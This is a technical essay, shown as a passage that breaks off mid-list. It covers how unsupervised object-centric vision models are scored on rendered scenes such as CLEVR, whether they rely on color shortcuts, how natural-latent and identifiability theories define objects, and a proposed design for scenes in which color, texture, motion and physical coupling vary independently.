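# Rendered scenes that separate object boundaries from appearance and dynamics

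## What an object is in a rendered scene, and how learners are scored on finding it

A rendered scene is an image that a graphics program computes from a description of shapes, materials, lights and a camera. Vision researchers use such scenes to test whether a model can divide an image into objects, because the description specifies where every object is. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain gray backdrop, and has since become a standard test of this kind.

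A picture in that style might show a red cube, a cyan sphere and a yellow cylinder, standing apart from one another on a gray background. Ignoring highlights and shading, grouping its pixels by color gives the same four groups as grouping them by object (cube, sphere, cylinder and background). A model that outputs these groups may represent physical objects or only colors, and we can't tell which from this picture.

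The difference bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the physical world has low-dimensional summaries, that many different kinds of learner will learn roughly the same ones, and that these match the concepts humans already have. (Its mathematical version rests on natural latents, variables that, once known, make the parts of a system independent of each other.) Physical objects are an obvious candidate, because a few numbers for position, orientation and weight cover most of what anyone needs to know about a cup. A network that trains only on pixels gives the hypothesis some support if it learns to pick out cups and cubes, but very little if it learns to pick out patches of red that coincide with cubes because a designer painted the cubes red.

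### Where the masks come from

In a rendered scene, an object is whatever the designer declared to be one. The CLEVR program first samples a scene graph, which lists three to ten objects with random shapes, sizes, materials, colors and positions. It ensures that no two objects intersect and that each is at least partly visible, shifts the lights and camera slightly, and passes the scene to the 3D software Blender. To color a pixel, the renderer must determine which surface is visible there, so it can also record which object that surface belongs to. Splitting this record by object gives the ground-truth masks. Each mask covers only the visible part of its object, and floor in shadow is labeled as floor.

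Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR for question answering, so they did not need masks. Kabra, Burgess and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Datasets*, adapted the CLEVR script to render new images with masks. Each entity's mask stores 255 for pixels that belong to the entity and 0 for all others. The same collection contains Multi-dSprites, a simpler dataset of flat ovals, hearts and squares that sometimes overlap. It comes in three versions: white sprites on black, colored sprites on gray, and colored sprites on a colored background. Rich annotations like these, along with full control over the data, are part of the case for *Kubric*, an open-source generator of images and video.

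The dataset designer's decision about what counts as an object is final, even where it looks odd. Objects Room, another dataset in the Kabra collection, gives each half of the wall its own mask. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) point out that there is no agreed definition of an object, inside machine learning or outside it. They settle for the properties that each dataset annotates, and concede that one could just as well treat faces and edges as the objects and build shapes out of them. In *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) gave their model, IODINE, an arrangement of Tetris-like blocks with three equally valid decompositions. It produced different ones on different runs, and scoring them against a single ground-truth mask would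 count some of those valid answers as wrong.

### Learning objects without labels

Unsupervised object-centric learning uses the masks only for scoring. The model trains on images alone and has to turn each image $x$ into a set of vectors $\{z_1, \dots, z_K\}$, called slots, ideally with one slot per object. All slots share one format, so any slot can hold any object.

The best-known way to fill the slots is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. *QASA* (2026) still describes it as a mainstream paradigm.

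1. *Encode.* A convolutional network turns the image into $N$ feature vectors, one for each location on a grid, and adds information about position to each.
2. *Start the slots.* The model draws $K$ slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learns. The random draw makes the slots differ from one another at the outset.
3. *Compete.* For every location $i$ and slot $j$ the model computes a similarity $M_{ij} = k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}$, where $x_i$ is the feature vector, $s_j$ is the slot, and $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into $D$ dimensions. It then converts the similarities into shares, $a_{ij} = e^{M_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{M_{il}}$. The sum runs over slots, so the shares at each location add up to one, and whatever one slot gains there the others lose. With three slots and similarities of 2, 0 and 0, the first slot takes about 79 percent of the location.
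4. *Update.* Each slot receives the average of the features (after a third learned map), weighted by its shares. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that decides how much of an old value to keep, merges this average into the slot. Steps 3 and 4 run three times during training.
5. *Decode.* The model copies each slot onto every position of a blank grid, adds coordinates, and passes the grid through a convolutional network that all slots share. The output is a color and a mask value for every pixel. A second softmax turns the mask values into weights that add up to one across slots, and the weighted sum of the $K$ pictures is the reconstruction.
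6. *Compare with the input.* The training loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image.

Nothing in this loop refers to objects. When slots do come to hold objects, it is probably because each slot is a short vector, and an image is easier to rebuild from short vectors if each one describes something simple. A patch of uniform color is among the simplest things an image can contain. Locatello and colleagues compare their procedure to soft k-means clustering with a learned measure of similarity and a learned update, and clustering follows whatever regularity is easiest to exploit. In *CLEVRTEX*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) found that textured scenes were hard for all the models they tried, and they suspect that the reconstruction objective is part of the reason these models rely on uniform appearance. Some later methods have changed the objective.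 DINOSAUR, as described in *QASA*, reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels.

### Two scores for the same segmentation

Suppose an image has 24 pixels. The true masks are on the left, with A and B marking the two objects and dots marking the background. The slot that a model assigned to each pixel is on the right.

```
true masks         predicted slots

. . . . . .        1 1 1 2 2 2
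A A . . B B        1 1 3 3 2 2
A A . . B B        1 1 3 3 2 2
. . . . . .        1 1 1 2 2 2
```

Most papers in the field report ARI-FG, the adjusted Rand index on foreground pixels. To compute it, one first throws away every pixel that is background in the true masks, which here leaves eight. One then looks at all 28 pairs of these pixels. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that lie together in the true masks, $Q$ the number that lie together in the prediction, $S$ the number that lie together in both, and $E = PQ/28$ the value of $S$ to expect by chance. The index is

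$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - E},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing. All of A is in slot 1 and all of B is in slot 2, so $P$, $Q$ and $S$ are each 12 and the score is a perfect 1.

The mean intersection over union, or mIoU, includes the background. It pairs each true mask with a single slot to maximize the total overlap, then divides the number of pixels each pair shares by the number that either covers. Object A's 4 pixels all lie in slot 1, which covers 10, so its value is 0.4, and B gets the same. Slot 3 contains only 4 of the background's 16 pixels and no others, so the background's value is 0.25. The mean of the three values is 0.35.

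Slots 1 and 2 together include 12 of the 16 background pixels, but this does not affect ARI-FG. Moving just one foreground pixel from A into slot 2, however, lowers the score from 1 to about 0.49.

Real models show the same gap. When Karazija and colleagues trained Slot Attention on CLEVR three times, it averaged 95.9 percent on ARI-FG and 36.6 percent on mIoU, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points in mIoU between runs. SPAIR*, a model that first cuts out a small window around each object, had a much lower ARI-FG (77.1 percent) and a much higher mIoU (66.0 percent), so which model is better at finding objects depends on the score. Locatello and colleagues had already noticed that Slot Attention tends to spread a uniform background across all slots, and they judged this harmless to the separation of objects. That is fair if the aim is to tell the cube from the sphere, but a slot that contains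 the cube and a good part of the floor puts the cube's boundary in the wrong place.

The adjusted Rand index is still useful. Dittadi and colleagues trained four object-centric models on five datasets, with ten random seeds each, and then tested how well a small network could predict an object's properties, such as its shape or color, from the slots. The adjusted Rand index tracked this consistently, while two other segmentation measures, neither of them mIoU, did so on only some datasets. A high Rand index therefore probably means that the slots hold usable information about separate objects, but mIoU is more relevant to claims about boundaries.

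### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is an observable property that may show where an object ends, such as color, texture, motion or the response to a push. A cue is aligned when its boundaries match those of the objects, as color's do in a scene with a red cube, a cyan sphere and a yellow cylinder. It is uninformative when it does not help locate a boundary. For example, when two white sprites overlap on a black background, color does not show where one ends and the other begins. A cue is conflicting when its boundaries cut across objects, as color's would on a cube that is half red and half blue.

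A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in the training scenes only because some cue happens to match it there. With this danger in mind, Johnson and colleagues named their dataset after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. They took great care to keep shortcuts out of the questions. But nobody had yet thought of using the pictures to grade segmentation, and each object in them had a single color, which could serve as a shortcut for that task.

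The color shortcut in CLEVR is to treat each connected patch of color as one object. Making one group per color would often merge separate objects, because there are only eight colors. If each object's color is chosen independently and with equal probability, a scene with six objects has about a 92 percent chance of containing at least two that match. Grouping by connected patch fails only when two objects of the same color touch or overlap in the image, so color in CLEVR is very nearly, but not perfectly, aligned with object boundaries.

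Some evidence suggests that models do use color. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE, which also learns by reconstruction, on ImageNet photographs, it divided them mostly into regions of similar color and seldom into meaningful objects. *ROOTS* (2020) reports that IODINE also tended to split a single Shepard-Metzler figure, which consists of joined cubes, across several slots according to color. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, still describe existing slot attention methods as overly sensitive to low-level features.

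The main counterevidence comes from images without color. Slot Attention reached 98.5 percent ARI-FG on a grayscale version of CLEVR with at most six objects per scene, against 98.8 percent on the colored version, and IODINE also worked on grayscale images. Greff and colleagues conclude that color is a strong cue for segmentation but not a requirement. The grayscale test is harder than it may sound, because most objects in these scenes are close to the same gray. Dittadi and colleagues list the red, green and blue values of CLEVR's eight colors, and under the usual weights for brightness, all but cyan and yellow fall between 73 and 87 on a scale from 0 to 255.

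The greyscale result still leaves much open, because each object is a smooth patch on a plain backdrop, and a rule about connected patches of similar brightness would do nearly as well as the rule about color. The greyscale model also trained on greyscale images, so its success shows that a model can learn the task without color, but not what a model uses when color is available. Slot Attention scored 69.4 percent on the white-on-black version of Multi-dSprites, where overlapping sprites merge into one white shape and the outline is the only cue. It scored 91.3 percent on colored sprites, even though those scenes contain more sprites.

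ARI-FG and mIoU cannot show whether a model follows color or something closer to an object, because both take only the masks as input. Two models that output the same masks get the same scores, whichever rule they follow. Telling them apart requires a scene where the two rules give different masks, and an unfamiliar color is not enough to create one. Dittadi and colleagues gave one random object in each test scene a new color and found that segmentation typically did not get worse. But the object was still a single color, so a model that only looks for patches of color would have passed too. When they instead covered one object in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, so that its surface was no longer a single color, the adjusted Rand index fell moderately in some cases.

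## Why physical objects might be natural abstractions

A ceramic cup contains roughly $10^{25}$ atoms, each with its own position and velocity, yet a few numbers are enough to predict whether it will slide off a table. The argument that physical objects are natural abstractions starts from cases like this. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that abstracting usually means summarizing whatever information in a chunk of the world is relevant far away from it. He takes it as an empirical fact that we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional, and thinks something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

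Most details of the cup don't matter at a distance because information about them is lost along the way. When one atom jiggles, it disturbs its neighbors, they disturb others, and soon no practical measurement from across the table could recover the original motion. Information the atoms share can still be recovered from there. Chemical bonds keep the cup rigid, so anyone who knows its shape, and the position and orientation of one piece, also knows where the other pieces are.

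The choice of chunk matters, though. A chunk made of half a cup and half a spoon needs two positions and two velocities. Its summary is about as long as the summaries of the whole cup and the whole spoon combined, but covers half as much material.

This is only a reason to think that short summaries exist. The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires different learners to arrive at the same summaries, which needs a further argument.

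### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be two regions of a scene or one region at two times. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved variable that the agent uses to explain the observations. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions.

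1. *Mediation.* Given $\Lambda$, the observables are independent: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Anything that $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$ is already in $\Lambda$.
2. *Redundancy.* Either observable is enough to work out $\Lambda$: $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any one region gives the temperature of every region, which is redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in a distant region, which is mediation.

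The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. To prove the exact case, suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, and suppose we can compute $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Given $\Lambda$, the value we compute from $X_1$ is independent of the value we compute from $X_2$. These are the same value, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$. A variable is independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

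A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least the same information. It is also the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables must carry exactly the same information, even if one agent records temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

For Alice and Bob, this means that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$, so Alice must be able to compute her latent from $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so she must be able to compute it from $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

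The theorem has three premises. The agents must make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they can disagree about the rest of the world. They must agree on at least one way of splitting what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent's latent must also satisfy mediation, which means it explains all the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Few pairs of trained networks clearly meet all three premises, which limits how directly anyone can test the theorem on them.

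The conditions don't have to hold exactly. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same median as the first, and leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median on average. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits. This tolerance matters for physical objects because even a cup flexes slightly. But natural latents don't always exist, even approximately. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and the parts are independent given its value.

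The guarantee covers what information a learner has, not how the learner stores it. If Bob keeps the raw contents of $X_1$ in memory, Alice's latent is a function of his, yet Bob has no concept that resembles hers. Wentworth and Lorell still expect learners to converge on natural latents internally. They reason that a system with limited bandwidth, which has to predict some observables from others, would benefit from passing along the smallest sufficient summary. This is plausible and fits the use of short slot vectors in object-centric models, but they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem.

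### Colored patches that move

The following example is invented and does not come from Wentworth and Lorell. A scene contains several objects, each made of many small patches. Each patch has one of eight equally likely colors and one of four equally likely directions of motion, so its color carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and its motion carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The information two patches share is the number of bits by which seeing one reduces our uncertainty about the other.

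In every world, each object has one randomly chosen direction, and all its patches move that way. Color depends on the world. In an aligned world, each object also has one randomly chosen color for all its patches. In a random-color world, each patch has its own randomly chosen color. In a one-color world, the whole scene has a single randomly chosen color.

| World | Bits shared by two patches of one object | Bits shared by patches of different objects | Natural latent over one object's patches |
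|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5 | 0 | color and motion |
| Random-color | 2 | 0 | motion |
| One-color | 5 | 3 | color and motion |

In the one-color world, every pair of patches shares the 3 bits of color, so only the 2 bits of motion separate objects.

In the aligned world, color is part of the natural latent. It is redundant because we can read it off any patch of the object. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a bike's color, which we can recover from any small patch of a picture of the bike. Color is also necessary for mediation, because two patches of one object still share 3 bits when we know only their motion. Still images from the aligned world don't show motion, so color is their whole natural latent. A network that trains on these images and groups patches by color makes no error by the theory's standard.

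Shape does worse than color on the redundancy condition. A patch from the middle of a cube's face looks much the same whether the cube is large or small, and whether it is part of a cube at all, so shape fails the condition over small patches of a still image. It can pass over larger chunks, or over time. Wentworth and Lorell discuss systems in which one component of the state stays fixed while the rest gets scrambled, and they expect the fixed component to be a natural latent between early and late states. A tumbling cube's shape is a fixed component of this sort, and so is its color if the cube is painted.

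Grouping by color is still a shortcut because it fails when the world changes. The theorem assumes a single fixed distribution, so it gives no guarantee about a network that is trained in the aligned world and then given scenes from the random-color world.

Varying the training scenes changes which latents are natural. Suppose half the scenes come from the aligned world and half from the random-color world. Two patches of one object now match in color with probability 9/16, and their colors share about 0.78 bits of information instead of 3. No exact natural latent exists between two single patches, because color is not redundant and motion alone leaves those 0.78 bits unexplained. Larger chunks have a good approximate natural latent, because a few patches are enough to tell whether an object has a uniform color. For example, four randomly colored patches all match with probability 1/512.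 This latent consists of the object's motion, along with its color if that is uniform, which seems right because an object doesn't need a uniform color to be an object.

When cues conflict, a learner can do better by grouping patches by something other than objects. Suppose two objects sit side by side and two horizontal stripes run across both. Each stripe has a random color, which takes 3 bits to describe, and each object has a random direction of motion, which takes 2. Describing one patch from each of the four places where a stripe crosses an object takes 20 bits if the patches are described separately. Grouping them by object takes 16 bits, 4 for the two motions and 12 for the four colors. Grouping them by stripe takes 14 bits, 6 for the two colors and 8 for the four motions. A learner with room for only one grouping therefore saves more by choosing the stripes.

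The stripe's color is also an exact natural latent over the patches in the stripe, just as the object's motion is over the patches in the object. The two conditions give no reason to rank one above the other. The stripes rank higher here only because this world has more colors than directions of motion. With four colors and eight directions, the objects would rank higher.

### Objects as parts of a rendering process

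A second line of theory starts from the renderer. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ask when a model trained only on images must recover each object's latent variables separately. They assume that a renderer $f$ produces each image $x$ from $K$ true slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per object. Each slot has $M$ numbers for properties such as position, size and color. The renderer must be smooth, invertible (no two sets of slot values give the same image), and have two further properties.

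The first, compositionality, means that no pixel depends on more than one slot. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when slot $k$ changes slightly, then $I_k(z)$ and $I_j(z)$ never overlap for two different slots $k$ and $j$. These sets can differ from scene to scene because objects move.

The second, irreducibility, prevents a slot from containing two objects. For a set of pixels $S$, let $r(S)$ be the rank of the matrix that records how each pixel in $S$ responds to small changes in each latent number. This is roughly how many separate quantities it takes to generate those pixels. Two sets of pixels are independent if

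$$r(S_1 \cup S_2) = r(S_1) + r(S_2),$$

and dependent if the left side is smaller. A renderer is irreducible if there is no way to split the pixels of any object into two independent sets.

Suppose the top half of a square has brightness $a$ and the bottom half has brightness $b$, and both vary freely. If the square never moves, each half has rank 1 and the whole has rank 2, so the halves are independent and count as two objects. If the square's horizontal position $p$ also varies, the top half depends on $a$ and $p$, the bottom half on $b$ and $p$, and the whole on all three. Each half now has rank 2 and the whole has rank 3. Since 3 is less than 2 + 2, the halves are dependent, and the square counts as one object despite its two brightness levels. The square doesn't have to move within an image for this, as long as its position differs from image to image.

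Brady and colleagues prove that if the renderer has these properties, and a model has an invertible encoder and a compositional decoder, each of the model's slots is an invertible function of the true slot for exactly one object. The model may describe an object in different coordinates from the renderer's, but it can't mix two objects in one slot or split one object across several.

The proof relies on the slots having limited space, as an example with two of the two-tone squares shows. Describing both squares takes six numbers, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. If it assigns both top halves to one slot and both bottom halves to the other, each slot has to store two brightnesses and two positions, so the model needs eight numbers but has only six. It could save space by storing the positions in just one slot, but then the pixels in the halves assigned to the other slot would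 depend on both slots, and the decoder would not be compositional.

Their second theorem turns this into something that a model can minimize. It uses a quantity called the compositional contrast,

$$C = \sum_{n} \sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert,$$

where $f_n$ is the value of pixel $n$. Each term multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another, so $C$ is zero only if every pixel responds to at most one slot. A model whose reconstruction error and contrast are both zero recovers the true slots.

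Brady and colleagues first tested this on artificial non-image data. They drew random numbers for two, three or five slots, passed each slot through the same small network to get 20 outputs, and joined the outputs. They trained 180 models, which differed in the number of slots, the weight on the contrast and the random seed. They scored each model by how well each inferred slot predicted its matching true slot, minus how well it predicted the other true slots. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, and models that didn't reach low contrast scored lower. The pattern was similar when the true slots were statistically dependent.

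They then trained Slot Attention and two other models, MONet and an additive autoencoder, on images of two to four simple sprites. None of their training objectives includes the contrast, but scores still tended to rise as the contrast and the reconstruction error fell. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the models found objects instead of colors. One latent number gives the color of a whole sprite, so color was aligned in every image.

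The models also had more space than the theorem allows. They had four slots of 16 numbers each, while a sprite has only five properties, so they didn't have to encode the scene compactly. Brady and colleagues found that the slots contained some information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. A slot can therefore produce a clean mask of one object while still containing information about others.

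Real images violate the premises in other ways. A pixel can depend on two objects if it lies on the border where they overlap, or if it shows a reflection or something seen through glass. Brady and colleagues acknowledge these cases. Even CLEVR is not strictly compositional, because its program shifts the lights and camera from scene to scene, which can change almost any pixel. The one-color world also breaks compositionality, because a single number affects every patch, and so do stripes that run across two objects. In these worlds no division into object slots is compositional, so the theorem does not apply.

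Brady and colleagues reject statistical definitions of independence, using the example of a coffee cup on a table. If we treated parts of the world as one object whenever they predict each other, the cup would tend to merge with the table, because seeing a cup makes a table more likely. Their rank condition avoids this problem because it concerns how pixels respond to changes within one scene, not how often cups and tables occur together. Natural latents, by contrast, are purely statistical. The theory can accommodate the cup and the table, for example with one latent for the room and another for the cup, but someone has to specify which parts each latent covers.

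Neither of the two theories ranks motion above color. Brady and colleagues point out that if the latent information shared across an object is its location, their definition resembles the principle of common fate and the idea of a Spelke object, a grouping of stuff that moves together. If that information is color or texture, the definition resembles the Gestalt law of similarity, by which people group things that look alike.

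A follow-up, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), gives assumptions under which an object-centric autoencoder provably generalizes beyond its training distribution to new combinations of familiar objects. This would cover a familiar red cube beside a familiar blue sphere when the two have never appeared together. The guarantee offers little help with a striped cube if every earlier cube had a single color, because the striped cube is a new kind of object.

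### Who divides the world into parts?

The calculation with colored patches assumed that we already knew which patches belonged to one object, which is what a vision model is supposed to find out. Wentworth and Lorell make the same assumption explicitly when they suppose that the agents agree on a way to break up their observations. In the earlier, looser version of the argument, Wentworth makes it by saying that we can pick the chunks. A definition of objects seems circular if it requires us to pick out objects first.

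Using pixels as the variables would avoid the circularity, since any two learners with the same camera can agree on them. But two fixed pixels belong to the same object in some scenes and to different objects in others, so in general they have no natural latent that corresponds to an object. Brady and colleagues address this by letting the set of pixels vary with the scene, but they assume a renderer that already has one slot per object.

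A reasonable reply is that a learner can work out the division and the summaries together. Clustering algorithms routinely do this. They start with a provisional grouping, compute what the points in each group have in common, reassign the points accordingly, and repeat until nothing changes. Each step relies on the other, yet the procedure usually settles on one of a few solutions. Slot Attention, which resembles soft k-means, works roughly this way.

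I think this reply deals with the circularity, but it allows more than one solution. In the striped world, grouping by stripe and grouping by object are both stable.

*One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, a post in Steiner's *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), treats the surplus of solutions as an objection in its own right, using human values as the example. People have many ways of talking about one another, and they use the name "human values" for more than one abstraction. If any of these is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even form a continuum. Someone who wants to point at one in particular then has to choose carefully, because the structure of the world provides most of the information needed to single it out but leaves a substantial part unspecified.

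The objection also applies to physical objects. A handle, a cup, a cup with its saucer, a stack of six cups and a pile of gravel all have summaries that are short compared with a list of their atoms. We can't use the uniqueness result to choose between them, because it covers only natural latents over the same parts. Someone who compares patches of the handle and someone who compares whole cups in a stack have chosen different parts, and each may find a natural latent. So for objects, the worry about too many abstractions is largely the same as the worry about who chooses the variables.

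Irreducibility gives a more definite answer, though sometimes an odd one. The handle shares its position with the rest of the cup, so it is never a separate object. Six cups that always appear in one rigid stack count as a single object, unless the renderer can also move them separately. So what counts as an object depends on which changes the designer allowed. Brady and colleagues leave hierarchies of parts and wholes to future work.

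*Contra Steiner* offers a different way out.

The post *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* treats naturalness as a matter of degree. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favor it and the more simply it fits into efficient representations of the world. AI systems would then mostly use the most natural concepts. The proposal is explicitly tentative, and the ranking of concepts depends on how naturalness is measured. For example, counting bits saved would rank the stripes above the objects in the striped world.

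A better reply, at least for objects, is that the candidates are discrete. If we start with one patch in the random-color world and keep adding neighboring patches, the group's motion can be read from every patch in it until the group crosses the edge of the object, when this abruptly stops being true. A cup plus a third of a loose saucer is a much worse candidate than a cup alone, because describing it takes a second motion. In the one-color world there are two stopping points, the edge of the object for motion and the edge of the scene for color. A learner may still stop at the wrong one, but it has only a few to choose from.

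*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the premise that learners share their observables. It suggests that for any abstraction one system forms, one could build another system that observes the same world through different sensors and does not form it. For example, a system without color vision will have no concept of blue. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only what both agents observe, but it limits how widely the theorem applies.

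It also gives a reason to treat color and motion differently, which neither theory does alone. A color camera, a grayscale camera, a sonar and a hand can all register that a cup moves as one piece, but only the color camera can register that it is red. If Alice sees color and motion while Bob sees only motion, the observables they share contain only motion, and so does the natural latent over them. Color may carry more bits in a given world, but more kinds of learner can group by motion, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about many kinds of learner.

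## How to build scenes in which appearance, motion and coupling vary separately

Natural latents and irreducibility both leave open whether a learner will group by color or by motion when the two indicate different boundaries. Most rendered scenes can't test this, because the program that makes them chooses an object first and then gives it its own color, surface and path, so all the cues mark the same boundaries. A designer can separate the cues by drawing the object masks first and then deciding, for each cue separately, whether it will match them.

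The closest published design is the Blender pipeline in Martin and Wallis (2025), *Controlled Synthetic Environments for Studying Mid-Level Vision*. It fills scenes with "digital embryos" that partly hide one another. A program grows these shapes by simulating embryonic development, and they resemble no familiar object. An experimenter can, for example, vary the target shapes' color while holding their size and shape constant. A later abstract, Martin and Wallis (2026), *Synthetic Scene Generation for Evaluating Visual Feature Contributions to Segmentation Decisions*, adds motion and describes scenes that have the same overall configuration and differ only in which cues are informative.

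Neither account includes causal coupling between parts, where pushing one moves the other. The design below adds coupling and cues that cross object boundaries. It combines existing designs, and nobody seems to have built all of it.

### Masks first, then everything else

1. *Draw the object map.* The map $O$ assigns every point on every surface to an object. It covers surfaces instead of pixels because paint has to travel with a moving surface.
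2. *Draw a rival map.* A second map, $R$, divides the same surfaces into other regions. The same random process generates it, independently of $O$, so its regions have similar sizes and shapes.
3. *Choose a setting for each cue.* An aligned cue follows $O$, for example with one color per object. A conflicting cue follows $R$, with one color per rival region. An uninformative cue follows neither, so either the whole scene has one color or every small patch has a random one.
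4. *Draw the values.* A random number generator picks the actual colors, patterns, velocities and joints.
5. *Render and save.* The program stores the images, both maps and the settings.

If the designer reruns the program with the same random numbers but changes one setting in step 3, the new scene differs from the original in only one cue.

Some existing datasets change appearance after the masks have been made. *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) applied neural style transfer to whole CLEVR and Multi-dSprites images, then used the original masks to keep the new texture on the objects and restore the original background. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) replaced appearance entirely by turning the motion in Kubric videos into moving random dots.

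Color and texture need some care, because a texture is itself a pattern of colors. One way to separate them is to write the paint at a surface point $p$ as

$$I(p) = c_{C(p)} + t_{T(p)}(p),$$

where $C(p)$ and $T(p)$ are the regions that $p$ belongs to for color and for texture, $c$ is a region's average color, and $t$ is a pattern that averages to zero. Each of the two can then follow $O$, $R$ or neither. Ready-made materials usually bundle them. In CLEVRTEX, the textured dataset by Karazija and colleagues, a material includes color, reflectivity and a relief that shifts the vertices of the shape, sometimes enough to extrude features or open holes. Swapping one material for another there can change an object's color and outline along with its texture.

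Three settings for each of four cues give $3^4 = 81$ kinds of scene. Changing one cue at a time from a fully aligned baseline gives only $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$ kinds.

### Nine scenes with 64 cubes

Suppose 64 small cubes lie on a flat surface in an 8-by-8 square, with a camera looking straight down. The four columns on the left are one object and the four on the right are the other. Hidden rods can join cubes. Equal gaps separate all the cubes, so a short push reaches a neighbor only through a rod. The rival map treats the top four rows as one object and the bottom four as the other. Each scene is a short video followed by a push on one cube, and matches scene 1 except for the changes listed in the table.

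| Scene | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cues aligned | The left half is red with stripes and slides up the picture. The right half is blue with spots and slides down. Pushing any cube moves its whole half and nothing else. |
| 2 | Color uninformative | All the cubes have the same average gray, but the stripes and spots remain. |
| 3 | Color conflicting | The top four rows are red and the bottom four are blue. |
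| 4 | Texture uninformative | The same fine grain covers every cube. |
| 5 | Texture conflicting | Stripes cover the top four rows and spots cover the bottom four. |
| 6 | Motion uninformative | Nothing moves until the push. |
| 7 | Motion conflicting | The top four rows slide left and the bottom four slide right. |
| 8 | Coupling uninformative | There are no rods, so a push moves only the cube it touches. |
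| 9 | Coupling conflicting | Rods join the cubes within the top four rows and within the bottom four. Pushing a cube at the top left also moves the cubes at the top right. |

Scene 2 could instead give each cube a random color. Either version hides the boundary between the objects, but a model that groups by color would merge the gray cubes into one object and split the randomly colored ones into dozens.

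Scenes 2 to 9 each have three aligned cues, which can hide which cues a model relies on. A model that uses color when it can and motion otherwise would pass both scene 2 and scene 6, and we might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. To fix this, we add four scenes, each with one aligned cue and three uninformative ones. For example, when only coupling is aligned, the camera shows 64 identical gray cubes at rest, and the objects become apparent only when something pushes them. This makes 13 scenes in total, still far fewer than 81.

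### At least one cue has to follow the objects

At least one cue must stay tied to the objects, or no model can recover them from what it observes. Let $X$ be everything a model can observe, including the results of pushes, and let $O$ be the object map. If all four cues are uninformative or conflicting, and the rival map is independent of the objects, then $I(O; X) = 0$, meaning that the observations contain no information about $O$. Any segmentation computed from $X$ is then also independent of $O$, so a model can do no better than guess a typical map.

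Of the 81 kinds of scene, $2^4 = 16$ have no aligned cue. They are still useful, because a model that does better than chance on them must be using some trace of the boundaries that the designer left by accident.

The cubes show why the label means so little in such scenes. If color, texture, motion and coupling all follow the rows, the scene is just scene 1 turned on its side. A model that reports a top object and a bottom object has made no mistake, even though the saved masks show a left one and a right one. (In a real dataset the rival map shouldn't always cross the objects at right angles, as it does here, because a learner that picked up on the rule could work out one map from the other.)

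The designer has to decide in advance which cue defines the objects. For physical objects I think it should be coupling, since a cup is still one cup after someone paints half of it, but not after someone saws it in half. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) makes a similar choice. It defines movable objects as coherent groupings of pixels that move in unison, and looks for them with virtual pokes.

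This choice changes the labels in scene 9. If coupling defines the objects, they are the top and bottom halves, and color, texture and motion all conflict with them. A model that follows color then fails, although it would pass on the same images under the other definition.

### Rigidly joined parts have to move together

Motion and coupling can't vary freely, because a rod between two cubes constrains how they move in the video as well as how they respond to a push. If the rods stay in place throughout, two combinations are impossible:

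- Coupling can't be aligned while motion conflicts, because the top and bottom of a rigid object can't slide in opposite directions.
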